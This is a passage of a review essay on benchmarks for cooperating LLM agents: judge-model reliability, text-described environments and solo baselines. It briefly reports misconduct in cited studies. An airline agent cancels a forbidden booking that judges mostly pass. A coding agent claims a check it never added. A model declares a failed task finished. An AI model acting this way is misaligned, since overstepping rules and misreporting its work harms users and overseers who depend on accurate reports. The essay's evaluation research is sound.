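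Some of these criteria have little to do with cooperation. An agent that ignores its assigned personality to give a teammate better advice could lose points. Other criteria overlap with the outcome, since the judge sees the results and has to consider whether the team made progress. If coordination scores did correlate with task scores, this overlap could be part of the reason.

Giving silent teams a zero is a more serious problem, because agents can cooperate without messages. In COOP²'s gathering game, teams of three GPT-5.4 agents averaged 809.0 points when they exchanged no messages and 266.8 when a leader coordinated them. There were only five runs of each and the results varied a lot, but the difference is large. An agent can't collect the game's most valuable resources alone, yet MultiAgentBench's rule would give the silent teams zero for communication. In AgentWorld, too, the amount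 of communication didn't predict success, and the model that communicated most came third of four. AgentWorld also classified Gemini 3 Flash's communication errors in 100 tasks, and the largest group, 37.7%, was stale or redundant messages.

### Comparing coordination with results

Zhu and colleagues published coordination scores for the same five models and six scenarios as the task scores. The last row of the table shows the rank correlation between the two sets of scores, calculated from their figures. It is 1 if the models come in the same order on both scores and −1 if the order is reversed.

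| Model | Research | Minecraft | Database | Coding | Bargaining | Werewolf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.40 | 54.40 | 40.00 | 67.24 | 73.36 | 60.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 49.50 | 75.00 | 37.70 | 67.18 | 71.46 | 60.60 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 72.00 | 69.00 | 40.00 | 74.40 | 69.56 | 76.30 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 55.90 | 63.60 | 60.89 | 76.20 | 72.00 | 75.90 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.00 | 61.50 | 43.22 | 66.30 | 74.20 | 60.10 |
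| Rank correlation with task score | −0.6 | −0.5 | −0.1 | −1.0 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

In all four scenarios where the agents share a goal, the correlation between coordination scores and task scores is negative. In coding, the five models rank in exactly opposite order on the two scores. GPT-4o-mini wrote the best software but had the worst coordination score, and the reverse was true of GPT-3.5-turbo. With only five models, these correlations are very imprecise, and the perfect reversal in coding depends on a gap of 0.06 points between two models. Still, the results don't support the idea that better coordination scores go with better task results.

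In the caption to their main results, Zhu and colleagues nevertheless call the coordination score a good indicator of the task score, since in three scenarios the model with the highest task score also has the highest coordination score. The table shows only two such cases, GPT-4o-mini in bargaining and Llama-3.3-70B in Werewolf. Even three would be weak evidence, because with five models the leaders would match by chance in one scenario out of five, or about once across six scenarios. In the main text, they write more cautiously that the relationship is complex and that coordination can't make up for an inability to carry out the task.

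MultiAgentBench gives the example of Llama-3.1-70B in Minecraft, which has the highest coordination score of the five models, 75.00, but a task score of 0.21. Its teams got roughly one block in 500 right. Most of the function calls the model wrote wouldn't run, so the agents may have cooperated well but been unable to act on their plans. If so, the coordination score would have correctly detected good teamwork despite the failed result.

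The other possibility is that the judge rewarded plans and messages that read well. A score of 75 means an average grade of 3.75 out of five, and the criteria include whether the communication and planning moved the task forward. It's hard to see how a team that built almost nothing could earn that grade. Deciding between these explanations would require checking whether the agents' attempted actions followed from what they had told each other, and the coordination score doesn't include that check.

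*CRAFT* (Nath, VanderHoeven and Krishnaswamy, 2026) found a similar gap. Three "director" agents each saw a different wall of a block structure and had to tell a fourth agent, the builder, how to reproduce it. No agent could see the whole structure. The builder chose from a list of moves already known to be helpful, so its own spatial reasoning mattered less. Judge models graded the directors' private reasoning and public messages. Across 15 models, stronger reasoning didn't reliably lead to better coordination, and better individual communication didn't guarantee team success.

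CRAFT's design suggests why good messages may not produce good teamwork. The directors' views overlap at the corners, so two directors can give equally clear instructions about the same block, and the second tells the builder nothing new. Nath and colleagues argue formally that every director can reason and communicate well individually while the group still fails to give the builder the information it needs.

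### The human check

Zhu and colleagues compared the judge's grades with human ones. Six annotators familiar with language-processing research graded 60 Werewolf tasks, spread across the five models. Two annotators graded each task, using the same instructions and inputs as the judge, and the researchers averaged their grades.

| Model | Communication: people | Communication: judge | Planning: people | Planning: judge |
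|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.62 | 3.00 | 3.06 | 3.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 3.19 | 3.12 | 3.19 | 3.00 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3.94 | 3.89 | 3.44 | 3.89 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.75 | 4.00 | 3.44 | 3.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.61 | 3.00 | 3.33 | 3.00 |

The judge's and the annotators' average communication grades for GPT-4o-mini differ by 0.61, which is substantial when all the human averages lie between 2.62 and 3.94. The accompanying text wrongly gives the largest difference as 0.38, which is the gap for Llama-3.1-8B. The annotators rated GPT-4o-mini's communication almost a full point higher than Llama-3.1-8B's, while the judge gave both models 3.00. The judge and the annotators agree on which two models communicated best, so the judge's grades aren't random, but they seem to miss differences among the other models.

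Similar averages can also hide disagreement about individual games. If the judge gives one game a 5 and another a 1, and people do the reverse, the averages match. Correlations across the 60 tasks would reveal this. Zhu and colleagues mention three kinds of correlation coefficient but don't report the values or how often the two annotators agreed.

The choice of scenario limits the check further, because Werewolf is where the coordination score fits the task score best. Human grades for the Minecraft runs of Llama-3.1-70B, or for the coding teams that rank in opposite order on the two scores, would have been more informative. Even in Werewolf, very similar coordination scores can accompany very different results. Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-3.5-turbo are 0.4 points apart on coordination, but they won 35% and 9% of their full games. And since the annotators used the judge's own instructions, their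 agreement with the judge could show only that it applies those instructions as people would, not that the instructions measure cooperation.

### How far judge models can be trusted

GPT-4o was the judge in the Werewolf scenario, and judge models have improved since. Studies from 2026 suggest that their reliability depends heavily on what they have to decide.

Model judges do well on narrow questions with a clear standard. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a phone, a judge and human annotators agreed on 95.7% of individual criteria across 100 runs. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1, was 0.89. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) reports kappas of 0.84 to 0.92 for a judge given a list of subgoals to check, but it counted ambiguous cases as agreement, which inflates these scores.

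Long records are harder for judge models to assess. For *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), three annotators labelled each of 200 samples of coding agents' behaviour. Judge models agreed strongly with the annotators about specific matters, such as whether an agent had read a file, but struggled to decide whether it had followed its instructions, which required tracking its actions through a long log. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found substantial noise even in advanced models' judgements when they checked detailed criteria for research and coding agents. A majority vote over several judgements helped, but each extra vote helped less.

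Grading a team's coordination is closer to the hard cases, because the judge must make a broad judgement about a long record with no model answer for comparison. Crediting agents for milestones also requires the judge to work out who was responsible for what. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) posed the reverse problem, asking models to name the agent and the step that caused a team to fail. It tried showing the model the whole log at once, showing it one step at a time, and having it repeatedly choose which half of the remaining log contained the error. A later paper, *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), says these approaches have low accuracy and argues that they often confuse symptoms with causes.

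A judge model can also be consistent but wrong. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) ran 2,160 simulated customer-service conversations for an airline and a shop, and had a judge model read each transcript and decide whether the agent had succeeded. When the model judged the same conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. But its verdicts matched a check of the final database only 56.2% of the time, and a coin toss would match 50% of the time.

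In one conversation, a customer asked to cancel a booking that the airline's rules didn't allow the agent to cancel. The agent cancelled it anyway, the conversation ended politely, and the judge passed the conversation. Human annotators confirmed 11 cases in which an agent had made such a forbidden change. The judge passed 10 or 11 of them, depending on the information it received, and a stronger judge passed six. When the stronger judge was also given the airline's or shop's rules, it caught all 11, but it wrongly failed most of the conversations the agents had handled correctly.

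A simple program caught all 11 by checking whether the agent had changed the database when the task called for no change. The comparison favours the program somewhat, because it used the benchmark's answer key to determine whether a change was expected. Checks of the final state can also be wrong. Im cites a study of the same airline tasks in which 8 to 17% of the agents' changes broke the rules even though the final database was correct. In another study Im cites, of agents that browse the web, rule-based scoring underestimated how often the agents succeeded.

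Im's agents worked alone, so these figures don't directly measure errors in grading teams. The mistake is still relevant, because the judge gave too much weight to a smooth conversation and too little to what the agent did. *BabelJudge* (2026) lists related faults in judges that compare agents' records, such as preferring longer records and missing calls that use wrong values or name functions that don't exist. A judge with those faults could easily give a high grade to Llama-3.1-70B's Minecraft teams, whose messages were readable but whose function calls mostly failed.

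One remedy is to let the judge run its own checks before reaching a verdict. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, contrasts judges that score a fixed set of documents with evaluators that can do this. In Minecraft, such an evaluator could look up which blocks each agent tried to place and compare them with what the agents had promised each other. It would have less to look up in the research scenario, where most of the work is text that the judge already reads.

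## Why most multi-agent benchmarks describe the world in text

Most multi-agent benchmarks describe the world in text. MultiAgentBench, for example, gives its Minecraft agents a list of blocks. *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* (La Malfa, La Malfa et al., 2025) examines about 110 papers on benchmarks and evaluation and finds that the vast majority represent the environment as text. Liu and colleagues compare MECoBench with nine earlier benchmarks that have a spatial setting, and only two of those give agents images. Five of the other seven run in a three-dimensional simulator, so their designers could have shown agents the scene but described it in text instead.

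Reasoning-centric tasks such as coding are already in text, so they need no conversion. For a task set in a kitchen, someone has to write a program that describes the room in sentences. The details included in that description determine what the agents still have to find out, and therefore what they might need to tell each other.

### How a kitchen becomes a prompt

Collab-Overcooked, the cooking game by Sun and colleagues, is a good example because its appendix shows the key prompts and several of the kitchen descriptions that agents receive. The kitchen is a grid with two agents, a chef and an assistant. The chef has the recipe, a pot, an oven and the delivery point for finished dishes. The assistant has a chopping board, a blender and the dispensers for ingredients and plates. Both can reach the counter, and they can only pass things to each other there.

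The simulator stores the kitchen as a set of labelled values, such as where each agent stands, what it is holding and what is in the pot. Before an agent plans, a program reads these values and fills in a template. Part of the template stays the same throughout the game, including the rules, reply format and action definitions. The rest covers the kitchen's current state, the conversation so far, and the agent's record of its past actions and mistakes. A typical prompt is about 2,000 tokens long.

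Suppose the order is for a baked bell pepper. In the chef's first description of the kitchen, both agents are empty-handed and have no actions planned. The pot, oven, chopping board and blender are empty, as are three counters within the chef's reach.

The chef can choose from eight kinds of action and the assistant from six. Each is a function call, such as `pickup(apple, ingredient_dispenser)`. The model replies with an analysis, a plan made of these calls and an optional message to its partner. Since the chef can't reach the ingredients, it asks the assistant, both in ordinary English and as two function calls, to pick up a pepper and place it on the counter. The assistant then puts the same two calls in its own plan.

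A program checks each plan against the rules. If a call is impossible or refers to something that doesn't exist, the program returns an error message, which goes into the next prompt. The model tries again until its plan is valid or it runs out of attempts.

The need for exact names causes mistakes that a human cook wouldn't make. In one run, the chef asked for a cauliflower, and the assistant's analysis shows that it understood the request. But it wrote `dispenser` instead of `ingredient_dispenser`, so the first call failed, the later calls couldn't run, and Sun and colleagues counted the response as wrong.

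### Forced cooperation in Collab-Overcooked

The benchmark has 30 dishes in six levels of difficulty. The level depends on the minimum number of collaborative actions a dish requires, which rises from two for a boiled egg to 17 for a potato, carrot and onion patty. Dishes at the same level follow the same steps with different ingredients. The team has one and a half times the shortest possible time to finish.

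Baked pumpkin soup is at the third level. The assistant has to pick up a pumpkin, put it on the chopping board, cut it, pick up the slices and place them on the counter, then fetch a dish and place that on the counter too. The chef needs nine actions to bake the slices, cook them in the pot, fill the dish and deliver it.

Sun and colleagues compare what each agent did with the reference sequence. Let $m$ be the number of actions in the reference, $n$ the number of actions the agent took, and $D$ the number of reference actions it completed in order, counting from the first. The trajectory efficiency score is

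$$\mathrm{TES} = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,D}{m+\beta^2 n},$$

with $\beta = 0.95$. If a dish has several correct sequences, the program uses the one that gives the highest score. An assistant that completes all seven soup actions but adds three useless ones scores $1.9025 \times 7 / (7 + 0.9025 \times 10) \approx 0.83$.

The score also penalises actions that only look right. In one example, the reference has five actions, ending with putting chopped tofu on the counter. An agent chops the tofu, then picks up an egg and puts that on the counter instead. Its final call is identical to the reference's, so a common text-matching measure gives the agent's sequence 0.8. The trajectory score is 0.6, because the agent went wrong after the third action.

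Two other process metrics use changes in this score. A request counts as correct if the actions in it would raise the partner's score, and a response counts as correct if the partner's planned actions do raise it. In one attempt at a pumpkin and chickpea stew, the chef asked the assistant to cut the pumpkin but did not mention putting it on the board first, and the assistant added that step. Sun and colleagues treat the request as wrong and the response as right, which seems fair. The response is also a clear case of cooperation, because the assistant acted on the chef's goal and not just on the literal request.

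GPT-4o did best of the ten models that Sun and colleagues tested in early 2025. It succeeded in 94% of attempts at the easiest level, 34% at the fourth and 4% at the sixth. Pairs of people who got the same information in a more readable layout were close to perfect at every level. These scores are too old to show what current models can do, but the errors are still informative. Most of the larger models were better at responding to requests than at making them.

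Models also usually handled the first collaborative action in a recipe well but did worse on later ones, even when each step of the recipe corresponded to a single action. When Sun and colleagues moved later actions to the top of the recipe, most of the decline disappeared. This suggests that many failures came from losing track of a long list of steps. A cook working alone could make the same mistake, so a low score at the harder levels doesn't necessarily mean the models failed to cooperate.

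### Descriptions that do part of the work

Agashe, Fan and colleagues (2023) converted the original Overcooked game and three others into text for *LLM-Coordination*. Their descriptions give the model more help. Because language models are bad at reading grids, a program calculates the shortest path from each agent to each object and lists the number of steps, or notes that the partner is in the way. The model picks from a menu of the actions currently possible, and another program carries out the individual movements. The agent therefore no longer has to choose a route, which is a large part of the game for a human player.

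Hanabi, another of the four games, loses much less in the conversion. It is a card game in which two partners build sequences together, but each sees only the other's cards. They have a limited number of hints, and a hint can reveal only a colour or a number. It makes no difference where the cards lie on the table, so a written list contains nearly everything relevant. (Agashe and colleagues do add the next card that each sequence needs, because models often miscounted.)

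Hanabi was nevertheless the harder game for language models. In Overcooked, GPT-4-turbo beat agents trained for the game in three of five kitchens. In Hanabi, it scored 13.3 out of 25, while agents trained for that game scored about 24. Agashe and colleagues attributed this to the need to reason about a partner's beliefs and to the serious consequences of a single wrong card.

They also wrote 198 multiple-choice questions about 66 situations from the games. GPT-4-turbo correctly answered over 80% of the questions about the environment, but under 40% of those about the best next action for the team. A model can therefore understand a scene and still struggle to cooperate in it. Like Collab-Overcooked, this experiment used models that are now far out of date.

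### Reasons for the choice

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) say they used text in *GroundAct*, a set of written environments with physical limits, to isolate reasoning from perception. If an agent that sees images fails to fetch a cup, it may have planned badly or may not have recognised the cup. A written list rules out the second explanation. They go too far in attributing every remaining failure to reasoning, though, since a misspelt function call can also make a good plan fail.

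Wang and colleagues also mention that their simulator needs less computation. It records which objects are in, on or near each other and doesn't have to calculate collisions or continuous movement, so it is practical to run a very large number of tasks.

Agashe and colleagues give different reasons. Their text descriptions give a language model the same information that a conventional game-playing agent would receive, so the two can be compared fairly. They chose well-known games partly because these have clear scores and reproducible situations. That explains the choice of game better than the choice of text, though the two choices are easy to combine.

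Automatic checking is a weaker reason to describe the world in text than it first appears. Sun and colleagues picked dishes for which they could list the correct sequences, and GroundAct defines success as a set of conditions on the final state. Both methods need a simulator with named objects and actions, but the agents don't have to read text. CoCoBench, for example, gives its agents images and still computes its scores from the simulator's records.

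Other likely reasons have to be inferred. Software for running agents, such as MARBLE, already passes text and function calls between models and tools, so adding a kitchen described in text takes little extra work. La Malfa and colleagues make a similar point when they describe text as the standard medium for most language models, though they are critics of the practice, not its designers. Text observations should also be easier to reproduce, since they don't depend on how a particular computer draws a scene. The models' replies still vary, which is why Sun and colleagues ran each task ten times.

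Compatibility with older models probably mattered too. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 accept only text, so a benchmark with images would have excluded them from Sun and colleagues' comparison. This reason is much weaker now. For MECoBench, Liu and colleagues found models from seven families that accept images. Newer benchmarks that still use text, such as COOP², need a better justification, and the best one seems to be that text isolates planning.

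### What the written version leaves out

Most obviously, text descriptions remove the need to recognize objects. An agent in Collab-Overcooked never has to work out whether the orange thing on the counter is a carrot or a sweet potato. Text benchmarks can still require search. GroundAct's agents have to explore rooms before objects appear in their descriptions, though everything they find is correctly labeled. Benchmarks that use images can also make search easier. By default, MECoBench gives agents a list of possible locations for each object, because Liu and colleagues wanted to study cooperation rather than object-finding.

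Without recognition errors, agents also have no honest disagreements about what is there. If one agent reports that a cupboard is empty and another reports a plate inside it, they have to decide whose view was better or send someone to check. This is a useful test of cooperation, and it can't arise when both read the same accurate list. A designer could give two agents conflicting descriptions, but would have to invent the errors, which occur naturally when agents interpret images.

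Text descriptions often leave out position as well. GroundAct records connections between places but not coordinates, so two agents can't bump into each other or block a doorway. Agashe and colleagues include a little positional information by noting when a partner is in the way. Text can preserve much more. COOP², for example, requires three agents to line up behind a heavy block. Most benchmarks that omit position do so by choice, because models were bad at reading maps.

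Text-based benchmarks can also simplify timing. Collab-Overcooked carries out the agents' actions one after the other and then gives every agent the new state, whereas in a real kitchen the partner keeps moving while the agent thinks. The state description also includes the partner's planned actions, so an agent has less need to guess what its partner will do next.

La Malfa and colleagues identified only 22 works that model or discuss language-model agents acting at their own pace, without waiting for a turn, in a field where one reading list has more than 1,400 articles. Using images instead of text wouldn't remove the need to take turns. CoCoBench's agents see the room and still act in rounds, while a text environment could let events continue as an agent writes its reply.

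### Physical limits in written form

Wang and colleagues designed GroundAct to test whether a model can work out for itself that a job needs two agents. The benchmark has 1,500 scenarios and 16,592 tasks, mostly in workplaces such as laboratories and offices. A language model generated the scenarios. Programs then corrected many of the errors, and human annotators rejected about one in six of the remaining scenarios. Each object has properties such as weight and material, and each agent has a maximum load.

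In one task, two agents must move a genome sequencer to a cold storage vault. The machine weighs 100 kg and each agent can lift 9 kg. Claude Sonnet 4.6 brought both agents to the machine and had them lift it together on the first attempt. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, had one agent try alone. The simulator returned an error message with the machine's weight and the agent's limit, which almost gives away the answer. The model tried the same action again and then declared the task finished.

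This example shows that text can represent a physical constraint, but sometimes only crudely. Two agents that can each carry 9 kg should be able to carry at most 18 kg together, but the simulator let them carry 100 kg. An agent only has to discover that it can't carry the object alone, and never has to work out how many agents are needed.

GroundAct has three kinds of two-agent tasks. Explicit tasks include an instruction to cooperate, for example to open a heavy cabinet together. Implicit tasks omit the instruction, so the agent has to compare the object's weight with its own limit. Compound tasks combine collaboration with other demands, such as finding the right tool. The table gives success rates in percent, with simple single-agent commands for comparison.

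| Model | Single-agent command | Explicit | Implicit | Compound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.3 | 92.5 | 91.0 | 53.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.9 | 92.0 | 91.5 | 52.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.1 | 92.0 | 84.5 | 48.5 |
| GPT-4o | 96.6 | 90.0 | 77.5 | 32.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 91.1 | 82.0 | 63.0 | 36.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 89.7 | 56.0 | 65.4 | 28.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.2 | 38.5 | 13.5 | 1.0 |

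When the instruction to cooperate is missing, the success rate falls by 12.5 points for GPT-4o and 19 for DeepSeek-V3, but only 1.5 for Claude Opus 4.6. Qwen2.5-72B does better without it. The two columns contain different tasks, so small differences between them don't mean much. Still, the newest models in the table seem to have little difficulty noticing that an object is too heavy for one agent.

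The benchmark's headline result looks much worse, but most of the drop has some cause other than the missing instruction. *OmniEAR*, an earlier version presented at ICLR in 2026, reports a fall from 85–96% with explicit instructions to below 50% on compound tasks. The GroundAct abstract gives the lower range as 29–53% and attributes it to limits that the instruction doesn't mention. But that range matches the results for compound tasks, which are harder in several ways at once, and the instruction to cooperate is explicit in one of the paper's own examples, "cooperatively repair the malfunctioning television".

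A more basic limit on what these scores show about cooperation is that a single model controls both agents in GroundAct's two-agent tasks, as in CoCoBench's centralised mode, so neither has to adjust to the other. Wang and colleagues did this to keep communication problems out of the results. The model's standing prompt also explains the commands for lifting an object together and the order in which to use them. The implicit tasks therefore test whether a model recognises that it should use a second body. An agent in a real team would also have to get its partner to agree and arrive in time.

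A fuller description of the environment can make it harder for a model to see when help is needed. In one GroundAct experiment, Wang and colleagues gave models the complete graph of the environment, so the models no longer had to explore. Qwen2.5-72B's success on single-agent tasks that need a tool rose from 56.4% to 84.0%, presumably because the model could see where the tool was. But its success on implicit collaboration fell from 65.4% to 42.5%, and DeepSeek-V3's fell from 63.0% to 54.0%. Wang and colleagues think the extra facts hid the relevant one, the object's weight. They don't report this test for the newest models, which may be better at ignoring irrelevant facts.

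### The case against environments built for language models

In their position paper at NeurIPS 2025, La Malfa and colleagues argue that much recent work borrows the term "multi-agent system" without the ideas researchers have developed under that name since the 1980s. They criticise how the field handles social behaviour, environments, communication and claims of emergent behaviour. They examined more than 60 papers and found that only a few defined a clear way to measure emergence. The same criticism would also apply to MultiAgentBench's "aha-moments".

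La Malfa and colleagues contrast language-model systems with an older practice, in which designers modeled the environment first and assumed little about who would act in it. The same environment could therefore hold a robot, a conventional program or a person. Designers of language-model systems instead assume that every agent reads and writes prose. La Malfa and colleagues argue that the environment then inherits the weaknesses of language models. Long descriptions can overflow a model's memory and lead it to invent facts, ordinary language is ambiguous, and agents of other kinds can't easily take part. In their conference slides, they add that turning all perception into text loses information.

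They recommend environments with several kinds of input, in which an agent can act on what it perceives without first putting it into words. For messages, they favour structured languages that separate information from requests. "A car is coming", for example, could be an observation or a warning.

Parts of this argument are persuasive. A kitchen described only in text can't show how a language model would work with a robot that sees the same room differently. The point about ambiguity explains the failures in Collab-Overcooked less well. Its agents already make structured requests, much like those La Malfa and colleagues recommend, and they still ask for the wrong action or leave out a step.

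An environment is deterministic if the same actions always produce the same result, however unpredictably the agents choose them. So they also seem mistaken in arguing that an environment with language models in it can't be fully deterministic because the models' outputs vary.

La Malfa and colleagues consider objections to their position, including that most practical uses don't need open environments and that simple, modular systems are easier to build. Another objection is that progress on memory, cost and invented facts will remove the main drawbacks of text. This has some merit, since newer models do handle long descriptions better, but even a model with perfect memory can't recover information that the description left out.

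A better reply draws on Wang and colleagues' reason for their design. Leaving perception out is a normal way to run an experiment. If a team can't divide up the work in a recipe when every ingredient is correctly labelled, giving it images is unlikely to help, and the text version makes the cause of the failure easier to find. In software and database work, the agents would be working with text anyway.

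Text-based benchmarks can reasonably test planning and communication, but that doesn't justify treating a good score as evidence that the same team could work in a real kitchen. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their findings need checking on physical robots. La Malfa and colleagues complain that few researchers have shown interest in using the existing tools for building harder environments. MECoBench and CoCoBench, both from 2026, partly address that complaint by giving teams images, though their agents still wait for each other at every step.

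## Testing cooperation by comparing a team with an agent working alone

A solo baseline shows whether a team does better than one agent given the whole task. Tasks in text and code suit this method well, because a single agent can read both halves of a map or edit every file in a program. If the team does better, its members may have cooperated, and if it does worse, dividing the work hurt performance more than it helped. But either result can also come from giving one side more steps, time, computation or information.

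### What has to be equal

Suppose a key is in one of 20 closed drawers, and opening a drawer takes one step. An agent can't see which drawers its partner has already tried. The chance of finding the key then depends on the budget as well as the teamwork:

| Who searches | Total steps | Time in rounds | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Two agents that ignore each other | 20 | 10 | 75% |
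| Two agents that divide up the drawers | 20 | 10 | 100% |
| The same, after each spends two steps on messages | 20 | 10 | 80% |
| One agent | 20 | 20 | 100% |

Suppose two agents ignore each other and each misses the key half the time in 10 steps. Both miss it a quarter of the time, so the pair succeeds 75% of the time, compared with 50% for one agent with 10 steps. A separate step budget for each agent can therefore create an advantage unrelated to teamwork. If the single agent gets all 20 steps, even a perfectly coordinated pair can only match its success rate, but this comparison leaves out the pair's real advantage, which is that it needs half the time.

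A team and a single agent should get the same total computation if the concern is expense, or the same amount of time if the concern is how long the answer takes. Comparing the pair that divides up the drawers with the pair that doesn't is a better way to isolate the effect of cooperation. In this example, cooperation adds 25 points if it takes no extra steps, but only five if each agent has to spend two steps on messages.

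Steps are also only a rough measure of the computation a team uses. Each agent must read its own instructions and its teammates' messages, and a language model can often improve its answer by using more tokens to reason. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) therefore compares teams at a fixed total budget, which can be used either to make one agent stronger or to run several in parallel. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) reports that one agent with a library of skills can come close to a multi-agent system's performance with far fewer tokens and less delay. Results like this support the view in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) that, for agents that serve users, the multi-agent design is the one that needs to be justified.

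The solo agent needs all the information the team's members have between them, preferably in the same form. This requirement is easy to overlook. If two agents each hold half a map and the solo agent gets only one half, the team's lead shows only the advantage of having the whole map.

### Two halves of a maze

*The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) tests pairs of agents on mazes that neither agent can see in full. Each maze is a 6×6 grid of text symbols in which 30% of the cells are walls. Each agent receives a copy with about half the cells replaced by question marks, and the two copies together show the whole maze. The agents must agree on every move and make one move at a time, but they may describe the maze however they like. They have up to 50 turns.

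Because the agents can use any notation, a judge model extracts the agreed route from the transcript. A program then checks the route against the full maze, trying many possible coordinate systems. If $a$ is the length of the shortest route from start to goal, and $b$ is the distance still left from the last valid position, the score is

$$\frac{a-b}{a}.$$

A pair that stops two moves short of the goal in a maze with an eight-move route scores 0.75. The score is negative if the pair ends up further from it than where they started.

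In the two solo baselines, a single agent sees either the complete maze or both half-hidden copies, which it has to combine itself. Comparing these baselines shows how hard it is to combine the copies. Comparing the second baseline with a pair of agents shows what changes when the copies are split between two agents.

Of the 32 models, about half solved nearly every maze with the complete map. About a third did significantly worse with two half-hidden copies of the map. Almost all of them did worse again when paired with a copy of themselves. This last drop is the collaboration gap, and it was especially large for some distilled models (small models trained on the output of larger ones).

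The solo baseline is good but imperfect, because a solo agent could propose a whole route and review it before answering, while a pair had to agree on each move. Some of the gap may come from this difference in format rather than from having a partner. A solo agent that had to announce one move at a time would be a closer match to the pair.

Davidson and colleagues also paired different models with each other. The table gives the average scores for three OpenAI models, with the model that speaks first on the left:

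| Speaks first | With o3 | With GPT-4.1 | With GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.39 |

The pair of o3 and GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.77 when o3 started and 0.62 when GPT-4.1-mini started, a difference well outside the margins of error. The order made no difference for o3 and GPT-4.1, but it did affect pairs of models from different companies. Grok-3-mini and GPT-4.1 scored 0.82 when Grok started and 0.66 when GPT-4.1 did. Claude Sonnet 4 scored only 0.48 with a copy of itself but 0.86 with Gemini 2.5 Flash when Gemini started.

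The opening messages may explain this. In one example, o3 starts by listing every cell on its map with coordinates, explains that it counts rows and columns from the top left, and asks for the missing cells. GPT-4.1-mini starts by asking what its partner can see near the starting point. When GPT-4.1-mini goes first, o3 partly copies this style and plans one step at a time.

A run can fail when a convention is left unclear. Two copies of Grok-3 had trouble because one gave coordinates as row and column, while the other read them as column and row. The misunderstanding wasn't immediately obvious because the start, (1,1), and the goal, (5,5), are the same in either order.

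To test whether the opening matters, Davidson and colleagues had o3 start a conversation and then replaced o3 with GPT-4.1-mini. A single message from o3 improved the result substantially, even though o3 had seen only half the maze and so couldn't have given away the solution. When two weak models started the conversation instead, bringing in o3 helped less the longer they had talked. This is stronger evidence than the transcripts alone, because the same weak models finish the task and only the start of the conversation changes.

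The mazes also show that agents can disagree about a scene because one of them misreads an accurate text description. In one run, Gemini 2.5 Flash said a cell was a wall. Grok-3-mini pointed out that Gemini had earlier described it as open, and Gemini checked its map and acknowledged the mistake.

### Two programmers and one codebase

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks closer to ordinary work, with 652 of them based on 12 open-source software libraries. In each task, two agents must add different features to the same version of a program. The features are compatible, but they often require changes to the same lines of code. Each agent sees only its own feature description and works on its own copy of the program. The agents can message each other at any time and don't take turns, so a message can arrive too late to be useful.

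When both agents finish, a program merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. The pair succeeds only if all the tests pass. A small language model resolves trivial conflicts, such as different indentation, so these don't count as failures of teamwork. In the solo baseline, one agent adds both features.

| Model | Solo successes | Solo rate | Pair successes | Pair rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
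| GPT-5 | 315 | 48% | 183 | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 307 | 47% | 168 | 26% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 236 | 36% | 91 | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 141 | 22% | 87 | 13% |
| Qwen3-30B | 41 | 6% | 30 | 5% |

Khatua and colleagues describe the gap inconsistently. Their abstract says pairs have a 30% lower success rate on average, while the main text says about 50% lower for the leading models. The counts work out to 42% fewer successes for GPT-5, 45% fewer for Claude and 61% fewer for MiniMax-M2.

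A shortage of steps is unlikely to explain the gap. Each agent may take up to 100 actions, so a pair has up to 200 for the same work, and raising the limit didn't help. But the solo agent has better information. It knows both features and can test them together as it works, while the pair's changes are combined only after both agents have stopped. Human programmers would normally look at each other's code before merging it. The gap therefore measures the performance lost by dividing work between isolated agents, and poor teamwork accounts for only part of that loss.

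Khatua and colleagues also ran pairs that couldn't send messages, which helps to separate the two. GPT-5's success rate was 27.9% with or without messages, and Claude's was slightly higher without them. Messages did reduce conflicts, raising the share of GPT-5's tasks that succeeded after an ordinary merge from 13.9% to 20.4%, but the later stages of merging removed this advantage. The agents were using up to a fifth of their steps to avoid conflicts that simple software could often resolve.

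In one failure, two agents each had to add an option to a function that sorts items into groups. One option would make the function case-sensitive and the other would reverse the order. The agents exchanged ten messages with more than 3,000 words in total, mostly about which lines each would edit. They agreed on where to write the code without agreeing on what it should do. The first agent correctly left case sensitivity off by default, but the second reported that it was on, and neither noticed the contradiction.

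Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs and sorted the causes into three groups:

- **Expectation (42%).** One agent clearly says what it is doing, but the other proceeds as if it weren't. For example, an agent hears that its partner will insert a block of code and then writes its own part as if the block won't exist.
- **Commitment (32%).** An agent doesn't do what it promised. One said it had added a check at certain lines, and the check was missing from the merged program.
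- **Communication (26%).** The agents fail to exchange what they need to know, for instance because one never answers a direct question.

In the largest group of failures, agents didn't use information they had already received. A judge model that graded only the messages could easily miss these failures, since the messages may be clear. The percentages are only rough, though, because they come from 50 runs and the categories require interpretation.

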